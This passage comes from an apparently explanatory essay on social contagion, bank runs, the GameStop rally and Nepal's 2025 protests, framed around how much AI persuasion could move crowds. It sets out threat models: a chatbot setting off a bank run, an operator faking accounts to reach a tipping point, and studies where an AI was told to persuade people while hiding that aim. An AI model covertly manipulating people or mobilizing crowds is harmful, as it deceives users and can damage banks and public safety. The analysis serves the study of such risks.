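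When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06 points. Relative to the ordinary variation between people, these effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations. Participants wrote fewer than 200 words each that week, on average, so a drop of 0.1 points amounts to about one fewer positive word per person every five or six weeks.

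The experiment is good evidence that exposure changes what people write. It is poor evidence that their behavior changes, and word counts are also an uncertain guide to their feelings. No one had specifically asked the users whether they wanted to take part, and the journal's editor, Inder Verma, later published a statement of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out.

Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, studied the same question without altering anyone's feed. They used rain, the common cause in Weber's umbrella example, to separate influence from homophily. Rain in one city makes its residents' posts slightly gloomier but has no direct effect on their friends in dry cities. Those friends' posts still became gloomier. Coviello and colleagues estimate that a rainy day in New York produces about 1,500 extra negative posts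 there and 700 elsewhere.

### Behaviour that needs several contacts

In simple contagion, one contact is enough to spread something, such as gossip. A single gloomy post may likewise be enough to affect someone's mood. But people often need encouragement from several others before they adopt risky, costly or unfamiliar behaviour, a pattern that *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) and other studies call complex contagion.

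The difference affects which networks spread behaviour best. Gossip travels fastest through ties between distant groups, because contacts within a group mostly tell people what they have already heard. That repetition helps when people need persuading more than once. For *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010), the sociologist Damon Centola recruited 1,528 people and gave each anonymous "health buddies" in an online community. Whenever someone joined a new health forum, the study emailed that person's buddies to invite them. In half the communities, a person's buddies tended to be one another's buddies too. In the other half, the ties were random, though everyone had the same number of buddies.

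On average, 54 percent of people in the clustered communities joined the forum, compared with 38 percent in the random ones, and it spread more than four times as fast. A second invitation made people significantly more likely to join, and a third added a little more. Having more buddies in the forum also seemed to keep members involved. HealthDay, a medical news service, reports that 15 percent of members with one buddy there came back, compared with more than 30 percent with two and over 40 percent with three. Joining a free forum is easy and carries little risk, so people may well want more reassurance before they strike or march.

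Researchers still disagree about how far this result extends. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, argue from theorems and simulations that ties between distant groups speed up even threshold-based spread if people sometimes act before their threshold is met. In a model by Lorenzetti, Szekely and colleagues (2026), in *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies*, a new norm can spread through single contacts if it is easy to adopt and people conform little, but it needs several contacts if it is hard to adopt and people conform a lot.

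A determined minority can supply the repeated contact. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), 194 people in ten online groups played a naming game. In each round, two members saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it, winning money if the names matched and losing some if they didn't. After each group had settled on one name, the researchers introduced confederates who always used a different one. Where confederates made up less than a quarter of the group, only 6 percent of the others, on average, were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25 to 31 percent, most of the others switched. One of those five groups had only one more confederate than a group where the new name failed to spread.

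Centola and colleagues warn that the 25 percent figure is not universal. Their participants had no attachment to the old name and lost money whenever they failed to match a partner, so switching was easy once enough people had done it. The finding is a poor guide to how many people an AI system would have to persuade in a whole country. A quarter of the population is about sixty times the 0.39 percent whom Facebook's message moved to vote. In a small online forum, however, an operator might reach a quarter without persuading anyone, by creating the accounts itself. Centola and colleagues mention a similar practice in China, where the government has reportedly encouraged people to post anonymously on social media to shift the conversation.

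### How much contagion could add to AI persuasion

Suppose AI conversations directly persuade D people to act, and each person who acts brings in m others on average. Those D people bring in mD more, who bring in m²D, and so on. The total is

T = D + mD + m²D + m³D + …

Everything after the first term equals m times the whole sum, so T = D + mT. Rearranging gives

T = D/(1 − m)

as long as m is below 1. If m stays at 1 or above, the number who act keeps growing until few willing people remain.

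If a chatbot asked 10 million users to phone a legislator, and the request raised the share who call by 0.4 percentage points, about as much as Facebook's message raised turnout, the direct effect would be 40,000 extra callers. Suppose each extra caller prompts an average of m other people to call, and those people prompt others at the same rate. The total would then be 50,000 if m is 0.2, 80,000 if m is 0.5, and 400,000 if m is 0.9. A small change in m affects the total most when m is close to 1.

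Contagion can increase the total number of calls without making the busiest day any busier. If m is 0.5 and each round takes a day, the office gets 40,000 extra calls on the first day, 20,000 on the second and 10,000 on the third, and the later rounds eventually double the total. Contagion adds to the peak only if people pass the request on within hours, or if everyone has to act on a fixed date, as in an election.

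Dividing the votes that Facebook's message produced through friends by the votes it produced directly overestimates m. This ratio is more than 4 for 2010 and 2 for 2012. If m had been 2, the 90,000 people directly mobilized in 2012 would have brought in 180,000 others, then 360,000, and more than 90 million in the tenth round. The ratio is too high because it credits the newly mobilized voters with all of the influence on friends. In 2010 about 12 million people pressed the "I Voted" button after seeing the social message. Most of them would have voted anyway, but any of them could have prompted a close friend to vote.

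If the published totals are instead read as the sum of every round, m equals 1 minus the direct share, or about 0.8 for 2010 and 0.7 for 2012. These figures are probably also too high, because they rest on the same mistake about whose influence it was. The experiments show that m can be well above zero for an easy, socially approved action on a fixed date, but not how far above.

An older experiment comes closer to measuring how one mobilized person affects another. In *Is Voting Contagious?* (Nickerson, 2008), canvassers visited homes with two registered voters and gave whoever answered the door either an appeal to vote or a talk about recycling. About 60 percent of the effect on that person's turnout passed to the other resident. The multiplier is only 1.6, rather than the 2.5 the formula gives for an m of 0.6, because a household of two has nobody left to persuade after the first step.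 *How voter mobilization from short text messages travels* (Dahlgaard) cites a 2012 experiment by Sinclair and colleagues in which the effect of mailings spread within households, with no evidence that it spread between them.

For a chatbot's request, m would also depend on whether the people it persuaded told anyone, because a private conversation doesn't show users the faces of friends who have agreed. If people needed encouragement from several others before acting, m could be close to zero at first. Suppose 0.4 percent of the population, scattered at random, have been persuaded, and everyone has ten close friends. About 4 percent of people would then have at least one persuaded close friend, but fewer than one in a thousand would have two. Homophily would raise the share with two, because people open to the same request are often friends. An operator could also raise it by concentrating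 on one town or workplace instead of reaching the same number of people across a whole country.

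## GameStop and Silicon Valley Bank, two crowds that moved money together

The result of buying a share or withdrawing a deposit depends on how many other people do the same and how soon, whereas voting takes the same effort however many friends also vote. In January 2021 a crowd of small investors helped drive up the price of GameStop, a struggling chain of video game shops. In March 2023 depositors rushed to withdraw their money from Silicon Valley Bank, and it failed. The investors coordinated in public, while some warnings to depositors spread through private chats.

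### GameStop in public view

Investors on WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum, began promoting GameStop in 2019. They had noticed that professionals were betting heavily against it by selling its shares short. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less. If the price rises instead, short sellers may have to buy shares to limit their losses, which pushes the price up further. Traders call this a short squeeze. Throughout 2020, short positions in GameStop amounted to roughly 100 percent of the company's shares.

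No small investor could force a squeeze alone, so the plan paid off only if many people bought and held shares. On the forum, they could all read the same plan and see who endorsed it. Members posted screenshots of their holdings, which suggested that they had money at stake. The share price was also a public signal, which people could follow without opening Reddit.

GameStop's stock price averaged about $17 in December 2020, according to *The Chairwoman's Staff Report on the January 2021 Meme Stock Event* (House Financial Services Committee Republican staff, 2022). The price began to rise sharply in mid-January, when the e-commerce entrepreneur Ryan Cohen joined the company's board. On 28 January it reached $483, about 2,700 percent above its low on 8 January. The number of accounts trading the stock on a given day had grown from 10,000 to almost 900,000 in a few weeks.

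At 5:11 that morning Robinhood, a trading app popular with first-time investors, received an automated notice that it was about $3 billion short of the collateral its clearing house required. Clearing houses complete trades between brokers and demand collateral in case a broker cannot pay. Robinhood then let customers sell GameStop and several similar stocks but not buy them, and other brokers set similar limits. GameStop closed at $193.60, down 44 percent from the previous day. By the end of the first week of February the stock had lost more than 86 percent of its peak value.

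*GameStop report from SEC sheds new light on meme stock mania* (Harty, 2021) summarizes what staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, concluded about why GameStop's share price rose. Short sellers who bought shares to close their positions probably raised the price at times, but they accounted for only a small part of the buying. The staff attributed the weeks of high prices to "positive sentiment". They also found no evidence of a "gamma squeeze", in which heavy buying of options forces the dealers who sold them to buy the shares. Trading in GameStop options did rise, from $58.5 million on 21 January to $2.4 billion on 27 January, but most of the increase was in options that pay off when a price falls.

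So the squeeze may have mattered more as a reason to join than as a cause of the price rise. The SEC staff could not determine why people bought, because trading records don't show motives. The 900,000 accounts don't measure the size of the forum's following either, because they include sellers and people who had only seen the price on the news.

How the GameStop rally ended is clearer. The Republican staff and the House Financial Services Committee's Democratic majority disagreed about how well Robinhood had managed its risks, but agreed that the trading limits pushed prices down. Hundreds of thousands of people were trading through a handful of brokers, which could stop much of the buying within hours.

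### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of about $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold, along with a plan to raise new capital. Many of its depositors were technology start-ups that shared the same investors and advisers. Most of their money was above the $250,000 limit on federal insurance, so they could lose it if the bank failed.

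The next day, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, about a fifth of the bank's $200 billion in assets. People had been sharing warnings in private chat groups and on Twitter (now X). Cookson and Schiller (2023), in *The economists who studied the tweets that predated the SVB bank run*, describe a surge of Twitter conversation among investors before the collapse. Tweets containing SIVB, the bank's stock symbol, jumped at about 9 a.m. New York time on 9 March. They report that tweets using the bank's name followed roughly two and a half hours later.

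The order suggests that people who followed the bank professionally reacted first and the wider public joined later. But it doesn't show that tweets caused the withdrawals. Investors and depositors had both learned of the bank's loss the evening before, so the announcement could have set off the tweets and the withdrawals separately. No public record shows which depositors read which messages before moving their money.

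### Why a sound bank can fail

In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed how depositors can bring down a healthy bank. Banks promise to repay deposits on demand but lend most of the money for years. If too many depositors ask for their money at once, the bank has to sell its loans at a loss, and those who waited bear the cost.

Suppose 100 people each deposit $10,000 in a bank, which keeps $200,000 in cash and lends out the rest. The loans will bring in $880,000 if the bank can wait a year, but only $400,000 if it has to sell them today. The bank promises $10,500 to everyone who waits the year. If nobody withdraws early, it will have $1,080,000 and owe $1,050,000, so it is sound. But it can raise only $600,000 today, enough to pay 60 people. The table shows what one depositor can expect, assuming places in the queue are random.

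| Other people withdrawing today | If this depositor withdraws | If this depositor waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $10,000 | $10,500 |
| 20 | $10,000 | $10,500 |
| 26 | $10,000 | $10,108 |
| 27 | $10,000 | $9,945 |
| 40 | $10,000 | $7,333 |
| 99 | $6,000 on average | nothing |

Waiting pays better if there are 26 or fewer withdrawals, and withdrawing pays better if there are 27 or more, so in Granovetter's terms every depositor has a threshold of 27. But his rioters respond to people they can see, whereas depositors respond to what they expect others to do. If all of them expect calm, they all wait, and if all of them expect a run, they all withdraw, so either expectation proves correct.

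It takes very little suspicion to start a run. Suppose a depositor thinks that either everyone else will run or no one will, and puts the chance of a run at q. Withdrawing brings in 6,000q + 10,000(1 − q) on average, and waiting brings in 10,500(1 − q). Withdrawing is better when

6,000q > 500(1 − q)

which is true whenever q is above 1/13, or about 8 percent. A depositor who is 90 percent sure that everyone else will stay calm should still take the money out. The reason is that a needless withdrawal costs $500 in lost interest, while staying during a run costs an average of $6,000.

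This is why a private message can be enough to make someone withdraw their money. A depositor who reads in a chat that the bank is in trouble may not believe it, but may think there is a one in ten chance that other depositors have received the same message and will act on it. In this example, that chance is reason enough to withdraw. The lack of common knowledge is a much smaller obstacle to a bank run than to a protest, because a person who withdraws alone loses only a little interest.

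A chatbot could therefore help start a bank run without anyone intending it. If a bank announces a loss, thousands of its customers might ask the same chatbot whether their money is safe. Advice to move anything above the insured limit is sensible for each of them, but the bank may fail if they all follow it on the same afternoon. Customers who know that others use the same chatbot can also guess that those people have received the same advice.

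In a laboratory bank-run game, Chakravarty, Choo and colleagues (2021) gave participants identical information about a bank, presented as either good or bad news. The presentation changed participants' behavior, but only because it changed what they expected the other depositor to do. When the bank was sound on average, full disclosure of its finances made runs more likely. Laboratory games have few players and small stakes, so these results are better evidence that expectations matter in bank runs than of how large a real run would be.

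Deposit insurance removes most of the incentive to run. An insured customer of the example bank would get the $10,000 back either way and would have no reason to hurry. Real losses increase the incentive. If the loans would bring in less than $800,000 even after a year, each depositor would do better to withdraw even if everyone else stayed. Silicon Valley Bank had both uninsured depositors and real losses, so its run was probably part panic and part sound judgement.

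### How much Twitter added

Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, compared banks to try to measure how much social media contributed to the run. According to Fortune (2023), they collected about 5.4 million tweets about publicly traded bank stocks, posted between the start of 2023 and 14 March. They measured how much people tweeted about each bank from 1 January to 15 February, before the trouble began, and then how far its share price fell in the first half of March. The run could not have caused the earlier tweets, which rules out the simplest form of reverse causation.

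Banks with high exposure to Twitter lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value than other banks. Exposure mattered more for banks that already had classic weaknesses, such as losses on their bonds and many uninsured deposits. These banks also lost more deposits during the quarter. As the run unfolded, heavy Twitter attention over the previous four hours predicted further share price losses. Attention made the weaknesses more dangerous, especially when users widely retweeted the posts, but negative wording did not.

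The bank-run model would predict that pattern. A widely shared tweet, even a neutral one, shows depositors that other people are watching the bank. But exposure was not random, and banks that attract tweets may have customers or shareholders who react faster for other reasons. The estimate has also changed. In a June 2023 version, Cookson and colleagues put the gap at 6.6 points for the most exposed third of banks. The hourly results are for share prices, because nobody outside the banks has hourly deposit figures.

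In *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times*, Gam, Liu and Xu (2026) used quarterly data on American banks from 2009 to 2022 to study non-core deposits, the less stable kind, which include large uninsured time deposits. Customers withdrew more of this money when a bank's profits fell, and the response was 74 percent stronger at the third of banks that drew the most tweets than at the third that drew the fewest.

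When profits were better than usual, Twitter attention made no such difference. It also had no detectable effect on core deposits, which are mostly insured or in everyday accounts. The effect was stronger at banks with few assets they could sell quickly, where depositors have more to fear from others withdrawing. Gam and colleagues found the effect even among banks whose finances were easy for outsiders to judge. Twitter should have had little to add there, so the effect suggests it did more than inform people of bad results they would otherwise have missed.

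They also used a change unrelated to banking, Twitter's doubling of the maximum tweet length from 140 to 280 characters in November 2017. Banks that had drawn little attention then drew more, and their non-core deposits became more sensitive to poor results. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a plain comparison of banks, although other things may have changed for the smaller banks at the same time.

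European results are less consistent. Fascione, Jacoubian and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the App?*, studied large banks that the European Central Bank supervises. The worst 1 percent of outflows were about 0.28 points larger for each additional percentage point of the population that banked online. They found no causal effect of tweets on deposits, but they counted tweets by month, and a burst as short as the run on Silicon Valley Bank, whose depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day, would be hard to see in monthly totals. Giuliana, Panfilo and Peltonen, in *Digitalisation, social media and bank deposit dynamics*, also used monthly data, from December 2019 to October 2023, and did find an effect. Euro area banks attracted fewer deposits when tweets about them were negative in tone, even after allowing for the tone of ordinary news.

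### Rumours written by AI

In February 2025 the British research company Say No to Disinfo and the British communications firm Fenimore Harper published a test of whether AI could start such a panic. They used AI to produce false headlines, fake websites and social media posts suggesting that customers' money was not safe, and showed samples to 500 people in the UK, according to Tech Monitor. Of these, 33.6 percent said they were "extremely likely" to move their money and 27.2 percent "somewhat likely". About 80 percent said they would probably share the material, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated 'fake news' could harm banks* (2025).

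The firms used these answers to estimate that £10 of social media advertising could move as much as £1 million, according to Reuters' *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025). About 120 people would have to empty accounts with the average UK balance of £8,267, which works out to about 8 pence of advertising per person. The firms also projected that 1,000 advertisements would lead at least 405 people to withdraw a total of £3.3 million, and that withdrawals would reach £10.7 million if people shared the rumour.

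Nobody in the study moved any money. The forecast treats about 40 percent of the audience as certain to withdraw their whole balance, based on what participants said just after researchers had asked them to look at the material. People scrolling past an advertisement may not read it, and many would check with their bank or see a denial. Facebook's voting message changed the behaviour of about 0.4 percent of those who saw it. At that rate, four of every 1,000 viewers would withdraw their money, about £33,000 in total.

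*Keep calm and bank on* (Sandri, Grigoli and colleagues, 2023), a better designed survey, also points to a much smaller response. The polling company YouGov questioned 6,327 Americans for the study, starting on 28 April 2023, a few weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed. The researchers randomly chose about 1,000 of them to read that the bank had collapsed after a sudden run, and compared them with a control group of about 2,000 who did not read this. The news made people more inclined to withdraw money from their own banks. The researchers also asked how people would react to a given risk, and used the answers to estimate that the news would lead households to withdraw 2 to 3 percent of their deposits.

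This estimate is still based on what people said they would do. Only about a third of Americans knew of Silicon Valley Bank, so it implies that households as a whole would withdraw a little under 1 percent of their deposits. Deposits in the US banking system actually fell by about 0.7 percent in the days after the collapse. The two figures are less comparable than they look, because savings moved from one bank to another did not change the total.

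If 1,000 British customers with average balances withdrew 2 to 3 percent of their money, the total would be between £165,000 and £250,000, less than a tenth of the firms' lower projection. A rumour about a person's own bank might frighten them more than true news about someone else's. But banks and regulators can answer a rumour. In the American survey, other randomly chosen groups read about deposit insurance or a Federal Reserve statement that the banking system was sound, and both messages reassured people about as much as the news of the collapse alarmed them. A statement from President Biden reassured only his own supporters.

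The British study shows that AI can easily produce bank rumours, with 1,000 tweets generated in under a minute, and that many people find them worrying. But rumours have always been easy to invent, and central bank research has not yet established how many depositors act on an AI-written one.

### Speed and direction

Both crowds had financial reasons to act that did not come from social media. GameStop's short positions were unusually large, and early buyers stood to make a great deal of money. Silicon Valley Bank had lost money on its bonds, which gave its uninsured customers good reason to withdraw their deposits. The Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20 governments, saw only "some evidence" that social media contributed to the bank runs of 2023. According to Investment Executive, the board thought the companies and wealthy individuals at the centre of the runs probably also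 had other sources of information.

Studies of deposits also suggest that most withdrawals are a response to real problems at the bank. Gam and colleagues cite research that attributed two-thirds of withdrawals from a large Greek bank to its worsening condition and the rest to fear of what other depositors would do. In their own data, Twitter attention amplified withdrawals from banks that were doing badly but did not set off withdrawals from healthy ones. This suggests that social media affected how quickly people withdrew their money more than whether they withdrew it.

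But whether a bank survives can depend on how quickly depositors leave. The bank in the example could repay all 100 depositors if they left gradually over the year as its loans came due, but it can pay only 60 of them today. An AI system could therefore cause a bank to fail just by getting people to withdraw their money earlier than they otherwise would have. Timing also mattered for GameStop's buyers. Those who bought on 28 January had much the same reasons as those who bought in December, but many of the later buyers lost most of their money within days.

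## Nepal's protests of September 2025, organized on social media and Discord

Someone who protests alone against a government may be beaten or arrested, so would-be protesters have a stronger reason than bank depositors to find out beforehand whether others are coming. In September 2025, after Nepal's government had blocked most of the platforms they used, young Nepalis found out in public, within four days, whether others would join them.

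### From a hashtag to the fall of a government

In late August and early September, Nepalis began sharing photos and videos of politicians' children living in luxury, often next to scenes of ordinary hardship. They called these children "nepo babies" or "nepo kids". According to the Deccan Herald, one popular photo purportedly showed a minister's son with Louis Vuitton and Cartier boxes stacked in the shape of a Christmas tree. Young people in the Philippines and Indonesia had started the trend. *One year on*, an inquiry by the Nepali news site Onlinekhabar into who called the protest, traced one of the first Nepali examples on TikTok to 2 September. That post drew more than 350,000 views, and some commenters wrote that it was now Nepal's turn.

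On 4 September the government ordered internet providers to block 26 platforms that had not registered with it, including Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and WhatsApp. TikTok had registered and stayed online. Two days later a provincial minister's car hit an eleven-year-old girl near Kathmandu, the capital, and drove away. *From Streets to Discord* (Mulmi, 2025) reports that Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli brushed this off as "normal".

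On the morning of 8 September, thousands of people, many in school uniform, marched towards parliament. Some overran a lightly guarded barrier and threw bricks. Police used water cannon and tear gas, then live ammunition. Nineteen protesters died that day, 17 of them outside parliament, according to Nieman Reports' *Generation Discord*. The Kathmandu Post's *Panel finds no basis to prosecute security chiefs over September killings* (2026) reports that an official inquiry could not establish who fired the fatal shots.

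The government announced the end of the ban that day, but on 9 September larger crowds defied a curfew. Arsonists burned parliament, the Supreme Court and the prime minister's office, and Oli resigned. At least 77 people died over the two days, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

The army chief then asked representatives of the young protesters who should lead the country. They polled members of a Discord server, a group of chat rooms on an app popular with video gamers. On 10 September Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, won 3,833 of the 7,713 votes, according to the Green European Journal. That is just under half, although the magazine describes it as more than 50 percent. The poll had no legal force, but OPB's *How Gen Z-led protests put Nepal’s 1st female prime minister in power* (2025) reports that the president had appointed her interim prime minister by 12 September.

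### How people settled on a day and a place

The videos spread a grievance, and their view counts and comments showed each viewer that many others shared it. But the early videos did not give a time or place to gather.

The ban gave people a reason to act immediately. It was a common cause, since it cut everyone off on the same day, and also common knowledge, since everyone knew that others had lost the same services. It also affected people who had little interest in politicians' children. Over three-quarters of Nepali households rely on money from relatives working elsewhere, and many families used WhatsApp or Messenger to keep in touch with them. Small businesses lost their main way of reaching customers. Many people got round the ban with virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise where a user is connecting from. Proton VPN recorded an 8,000 percent increase in new users in Nepal.

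Nobody has established who chose 8 September for the protest. Sabal Gautam told Onlinekhabar that six school friends, all under 20, picked that Monday because they feared fewer people would come on Saturday, a holiday. An anonymous Discord user said about 15 people had first considered Saturday, 6 September, but worried that word wouldn't spread in time. At least 18 people who later emerged as leaders said they didn't know who had set the date and had learned of it from social media.

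From 6 September, posts with the date flooded TikTok, and influencers with as many as 350,000 followers urged people to come. Once so many people were repeating the date, it hardly mattered who had chosen it. Sudan Gurung, founder of a small charity called Hami Nepal, wrote on Instagram: "Bring your friends, your family, your courage, and your voice". Posts gave different starting times, and some named parliament, where demonstrations were prohibited, while others named the Maitighar roundabout. Marches in Kathmandu traditionally start at Maitighar, so people still had a good idea of where to find one another.

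Discord let people discuss the plan where everyone else in the channel could read it. According to Tech Policy Press, users of several servers discussed the march's slogans, time and place before 8 September. The best documented server, Youths Against Corruption, opened only at 9.35 pm the night before the march. The Green European Journal's account draws on the server's archived messages. At 11.27 pm a member complained that only 217 people were online and asked what so few could do. Another replied that this was decent for a platform most people didn't use, and predicted a turnout of about 2,000.

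By midnight, members had posted a website, advice on what to wear, and a list of duties for medics, observers and legal contacts. Organizers asked 140 influencers to share a QR code that led to the server. They also printed the code on banners so that news photographs of the march would spread it further.

The server was much less useful for holding people back. At 12.33 pm on 8 September a moderator asked all protesters to return to the starting point, but the crowd was already past the barricades. Members reported gunshots about eight minutes later. That night some members demanded ministers' addresses and called for revenge. The Green European Journal found that members had discussed and mapped all the properties that arsonists attacked the next day. Nobody has shown how many of the arsonists had seen those messages.

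### Numbers online and in the streets

No reliable count of the marchers exists. The Nation (Thailand)'s *Social media fuels Nepal’s Gen Z movement to topple government* (2025) puts them in the tens of thousands. The archived messages allow a rough comparison with the size of the main server:

| Time | Youths Against Corruption server | Streets of Kathmandu |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 September, 11.27 pm | 217 online | March not yet begun |
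| 8 September, 9.59 am | No figure | More than 2,000 at Maitighar, by one member's estimate |
| 9 September | No figure | Larger crowds than the day before |
| 10 September | About 160,000 members, 7,713 of whom voted | Army in control |

The server's membership can't be used to work out what share of online supporters marched, because most members joined after the march had started, thousands of them in the hours after the shooting. Some members also lived abroad and could not have marched in Kathmandu. The server did little to bring people out on the first morning, and much of its growth came in response to events in the streets.

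Onlinekhabar describes a Discord server that passed 10,000 users before the march. This may have been a different server, since the protesters used several. If the figure is right, about as many people may have discussed the march on Discord as turned up, though they were not necessarily the same people.

TikTok reached far more people than Discord, but watching a video there required almost no commitment. If 30,000 people marched, they made up 0.1 percent of Nepal's population of 30 million. That is a smaller share than the 0.39 percent whom Facebook's message prompted to vote, but marching carried far more risk than voting, and the marchers were all in one place.

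Participation in choosing a leader fell just as steeply at each step. One participant told BOOM, an Indian news site, that 30,000 to 35,000 people were listening to the debate. About a quarter of that number voted, or 5 percent of the server's members. The votes equalled 0.04 percent of Nepal's registered voters. The Nation (2025), an American magazine, doubts that poor people in rural areas had as much say as urban students and Nepalis abroad.

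### What people used AI for

Ayush Basyal, one of the organizers, told Nieman Reports that his team had tested memes on the chatbots ChatGPT and Perplexity to see which might catch on as slogans. Onlinekhabar found that the first posters announcing the protest at parliament on 8 September were AI-generated. The Morning Telegraph, citing The Times, reported that forum members asked ChatGPT for possible interim leaders and received a shortlist. The members held their own debate and poll, although the news site Charter 97 (2025) said in a headline that the leader "was chosen using ChatGPT".

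Before the march, anonymous accounts posted AI-generated videos of parliament burning. An AI-generated picture of Singha Durbar, the main government complex, on fire began circulating on 7 September, two days before arsonists set it alight. Umesh Shrestha, who runs a Nepali fact-checking site, wondered whether such images had incited violence. The images may have given people the idea, but the killings on 8 September gave people a much stronger motive. The police had seen such videos and announced extra security around sensitive buildings.

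The Israeli company Cyabra, which sells tools for detecting disinformation, judged 34 percent of the profiles it analyzed on X to be fake or suspicious. Onlinekhabar reported this figure under the headline *AI and fake accounts drove one third of online buzz*. But those profiles produced only 11.5 percent of likes, shares and comments, and a fake profile isn't necessarily run by AI. Cyabra did not measure whether the profiles led anyone to join the protests.

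Supporters of Oli's party, who opposed the protesters, later shared pictures of a rally that supposedly drew more than 500,000 people. The Taipei Times reports that Nepali fact-checkers traced the pictures to ChatGPT. Such pictures could encourage people who are waiting for others to join first. In all these cases, people used AI to make public material or to get suggestions, and none of the accounts describes a chatbot persuading anyone to march.

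### Would the streets have filled anyway?

Shaswot Lamichhane, an 18-year-old moderator of the server, told the Green European Journal that without social media it would have taken "an indefinite time" to achieve what the protesters did in 48 hours. Reuters's *Exclusive-Young activists who toppled Nepal's government now picking new leaders* (2025) reports a similar account from a dozen people involved in the demonstrations, who credited Gurung's use of Discord and Instagram. They know how they organized the march, but they don't know how many people would have come without social media.

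Body & Data, a Nepali digital-rights group, argues in *Media Monitoring of the GenZ Protest in Nepal* (2026) that foreign news organizations overemphasized the ban. It sees the ban as a catalyst for protests caused by corruption, inequality and failing institutions. Mulmi gives figures that support this view. Unemployment among people aged 15 to 24 was 22.7 percent in 2022–23, and more than ten corruption cases involving former prime ministers, ministers and officials came to light in 2025. Nepalis had also overthrown governments before, and their 2006 revolution against the monarchy came years before TikTok or Discord existed.

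But such long-standing grievances can't explain why thousands of people marched on one particular Monday. In March 2025 a royalist protest ended in arson, looting and two deaths, but it didn't grow into a wider movement because few Nepalis wanted the king back. Anger at corruption was already widespread then. By September people also had a complaint most of them shared, a new provocation and a date to march.

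TikTok was still available during the ban, and VPNs gave access to the other platforms, so the ban didn't test whether people could organize without them. The ban's effect also can't be separated from that of the platforms, since it made people angry because they relied on the platforms.

The two days probably need different explanations. The platforms matter most for the first, because it is hard to see how else thousands of people could have turned out on 8 September for a date that was barely public on the 5th. The killings matter most for the second. The government had given way on the ban by then, and the crowd included many older people, who had hardly used Discord. Gunfire made protest more dangerous and should have raised people's thresholds for joining, yet more of them came, so anger must have outweighed fear for many. Phones and social media spread footage of the killings, but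 news of 19 deaths would have spread quickly without them.

Without the platforms there would probably have been no march of that size on 8 September, and the government might have been able to ignore the march, like other protests, if the shooting had not happened. Even this may overstate the platforms' role, because Nepal's protests attract attention for having succeeded. Lamichhane himself says that almost all protests fail, and many of the failed ones also have hashtags and group chats.

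Protesters in Madagascar, Morocco, Peru and Bulgaria used similar methods, according to Nieman Reports, which says that foreign activists had joined Nepal's Discord servers and drawn ideas from them. Prakash (2026), in *Nepal's general election will test the political power of Gen Z*, also credits Nepal with helping to inspire youth protests elsewhere. In autumn 2026, Italian high-school students inspired by France organized through Telegram chats under the name Italia in Piazza. One chat became more radical and another more moderate, according to *Rapid Mobilisation and Organisational Fragmentation* (2026). Some of the similarity between these protests may not come from copying. A Bloomberg Economics analysis found that inequality, unemployment and corruption strongly predict youth unrest, so countries with the same problems might have had similar protests anyway.

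### A request without a crowd

A chatbot could have given each marcher the date, the place and a personalized reason to come. It could also have predicted a turnout of 2,000, as one member of the Discord server did. But its users would not have seen other people reading the prediction or promising to come. The next morning, they would have had to look elsewhere to follow reports from Maitighar as the crowd grew.

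For a risky protest, then, private conversations probably work best combined with something public. A chatbot could send its users to an open server, much as the QR codes did, and would only have to persuade them to look. There, they could see one another and judge whether enough people were coming. Users of a chatbot can also find each other on social media without its help, as they did in the Keep4o campaign to save GPT-4o. But a public meeting place exposes the plan to the authorities.

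## Experiments in which AI conversations asked people to act

Most experiments on AI persuasion record only what people say they think. A few also give participants the chance to sign a real petition or give away real money after a typed conversation, and compare them with a control group. These experiments are the best evidence so far of what a private conversation can get someone to do. Their requests are smaller than joining a march, and nobody has shown that a chatbot talked anyone into joining the one in Kathmandu.

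### A name and an email address

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments run in the UK in September 2025 and March 2026. They had 17,950 responses from 14,779 adults on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant rated their support for a real petition on a subject such as nuclear weapons, asylum seekers' right to work or the treatment of pigs. About four in five then chatted with an AI model instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing this aim. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. Conversations lasted about seven minutes on average.

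The researchers then asked everyone whether they wanted to sign. To count as having signed, participants had to enter their first name, last name and email address on a petition page, agree to receive emails from the campaign and click a button. They could give up at any point.

In the first experiment, the AI raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, with newer models and different instructions, it raised the share by 19.7 points. The AI had less effect on how much money and effort people gave. Participants in the first experiment had a bonus of between 50p and £4, and those who had talked to the persuasive AI gave the campaign 8p more of it on average. They could also earn money for the campaign by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. The AI added 2.3 clicks, and even that increase is not statistically significant when the petition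 on child poverty is excluded.

The effects on signing, 12.8 and 19.7 points, are 33 and 50 times the 0.39 points by which Facebook's message raised turnout in 2010. Most of that gap probably comes from attention, since Facebook users could scroll past the message, while these participants were paid to discuss the petition. The control group also had not discussed the petition before being offered it, so the effects include whatever a good leaflet would have achieved.

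Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* used a stricter comparison. Its 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India either talked to an AI that argued for one side or read cards slanted towards one side. They were then asked for a commitment in principle and for money. The AI could still change beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between topics and between countries, so the British petition figures may not hold elsewhere.

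### Changing minds and prompting action

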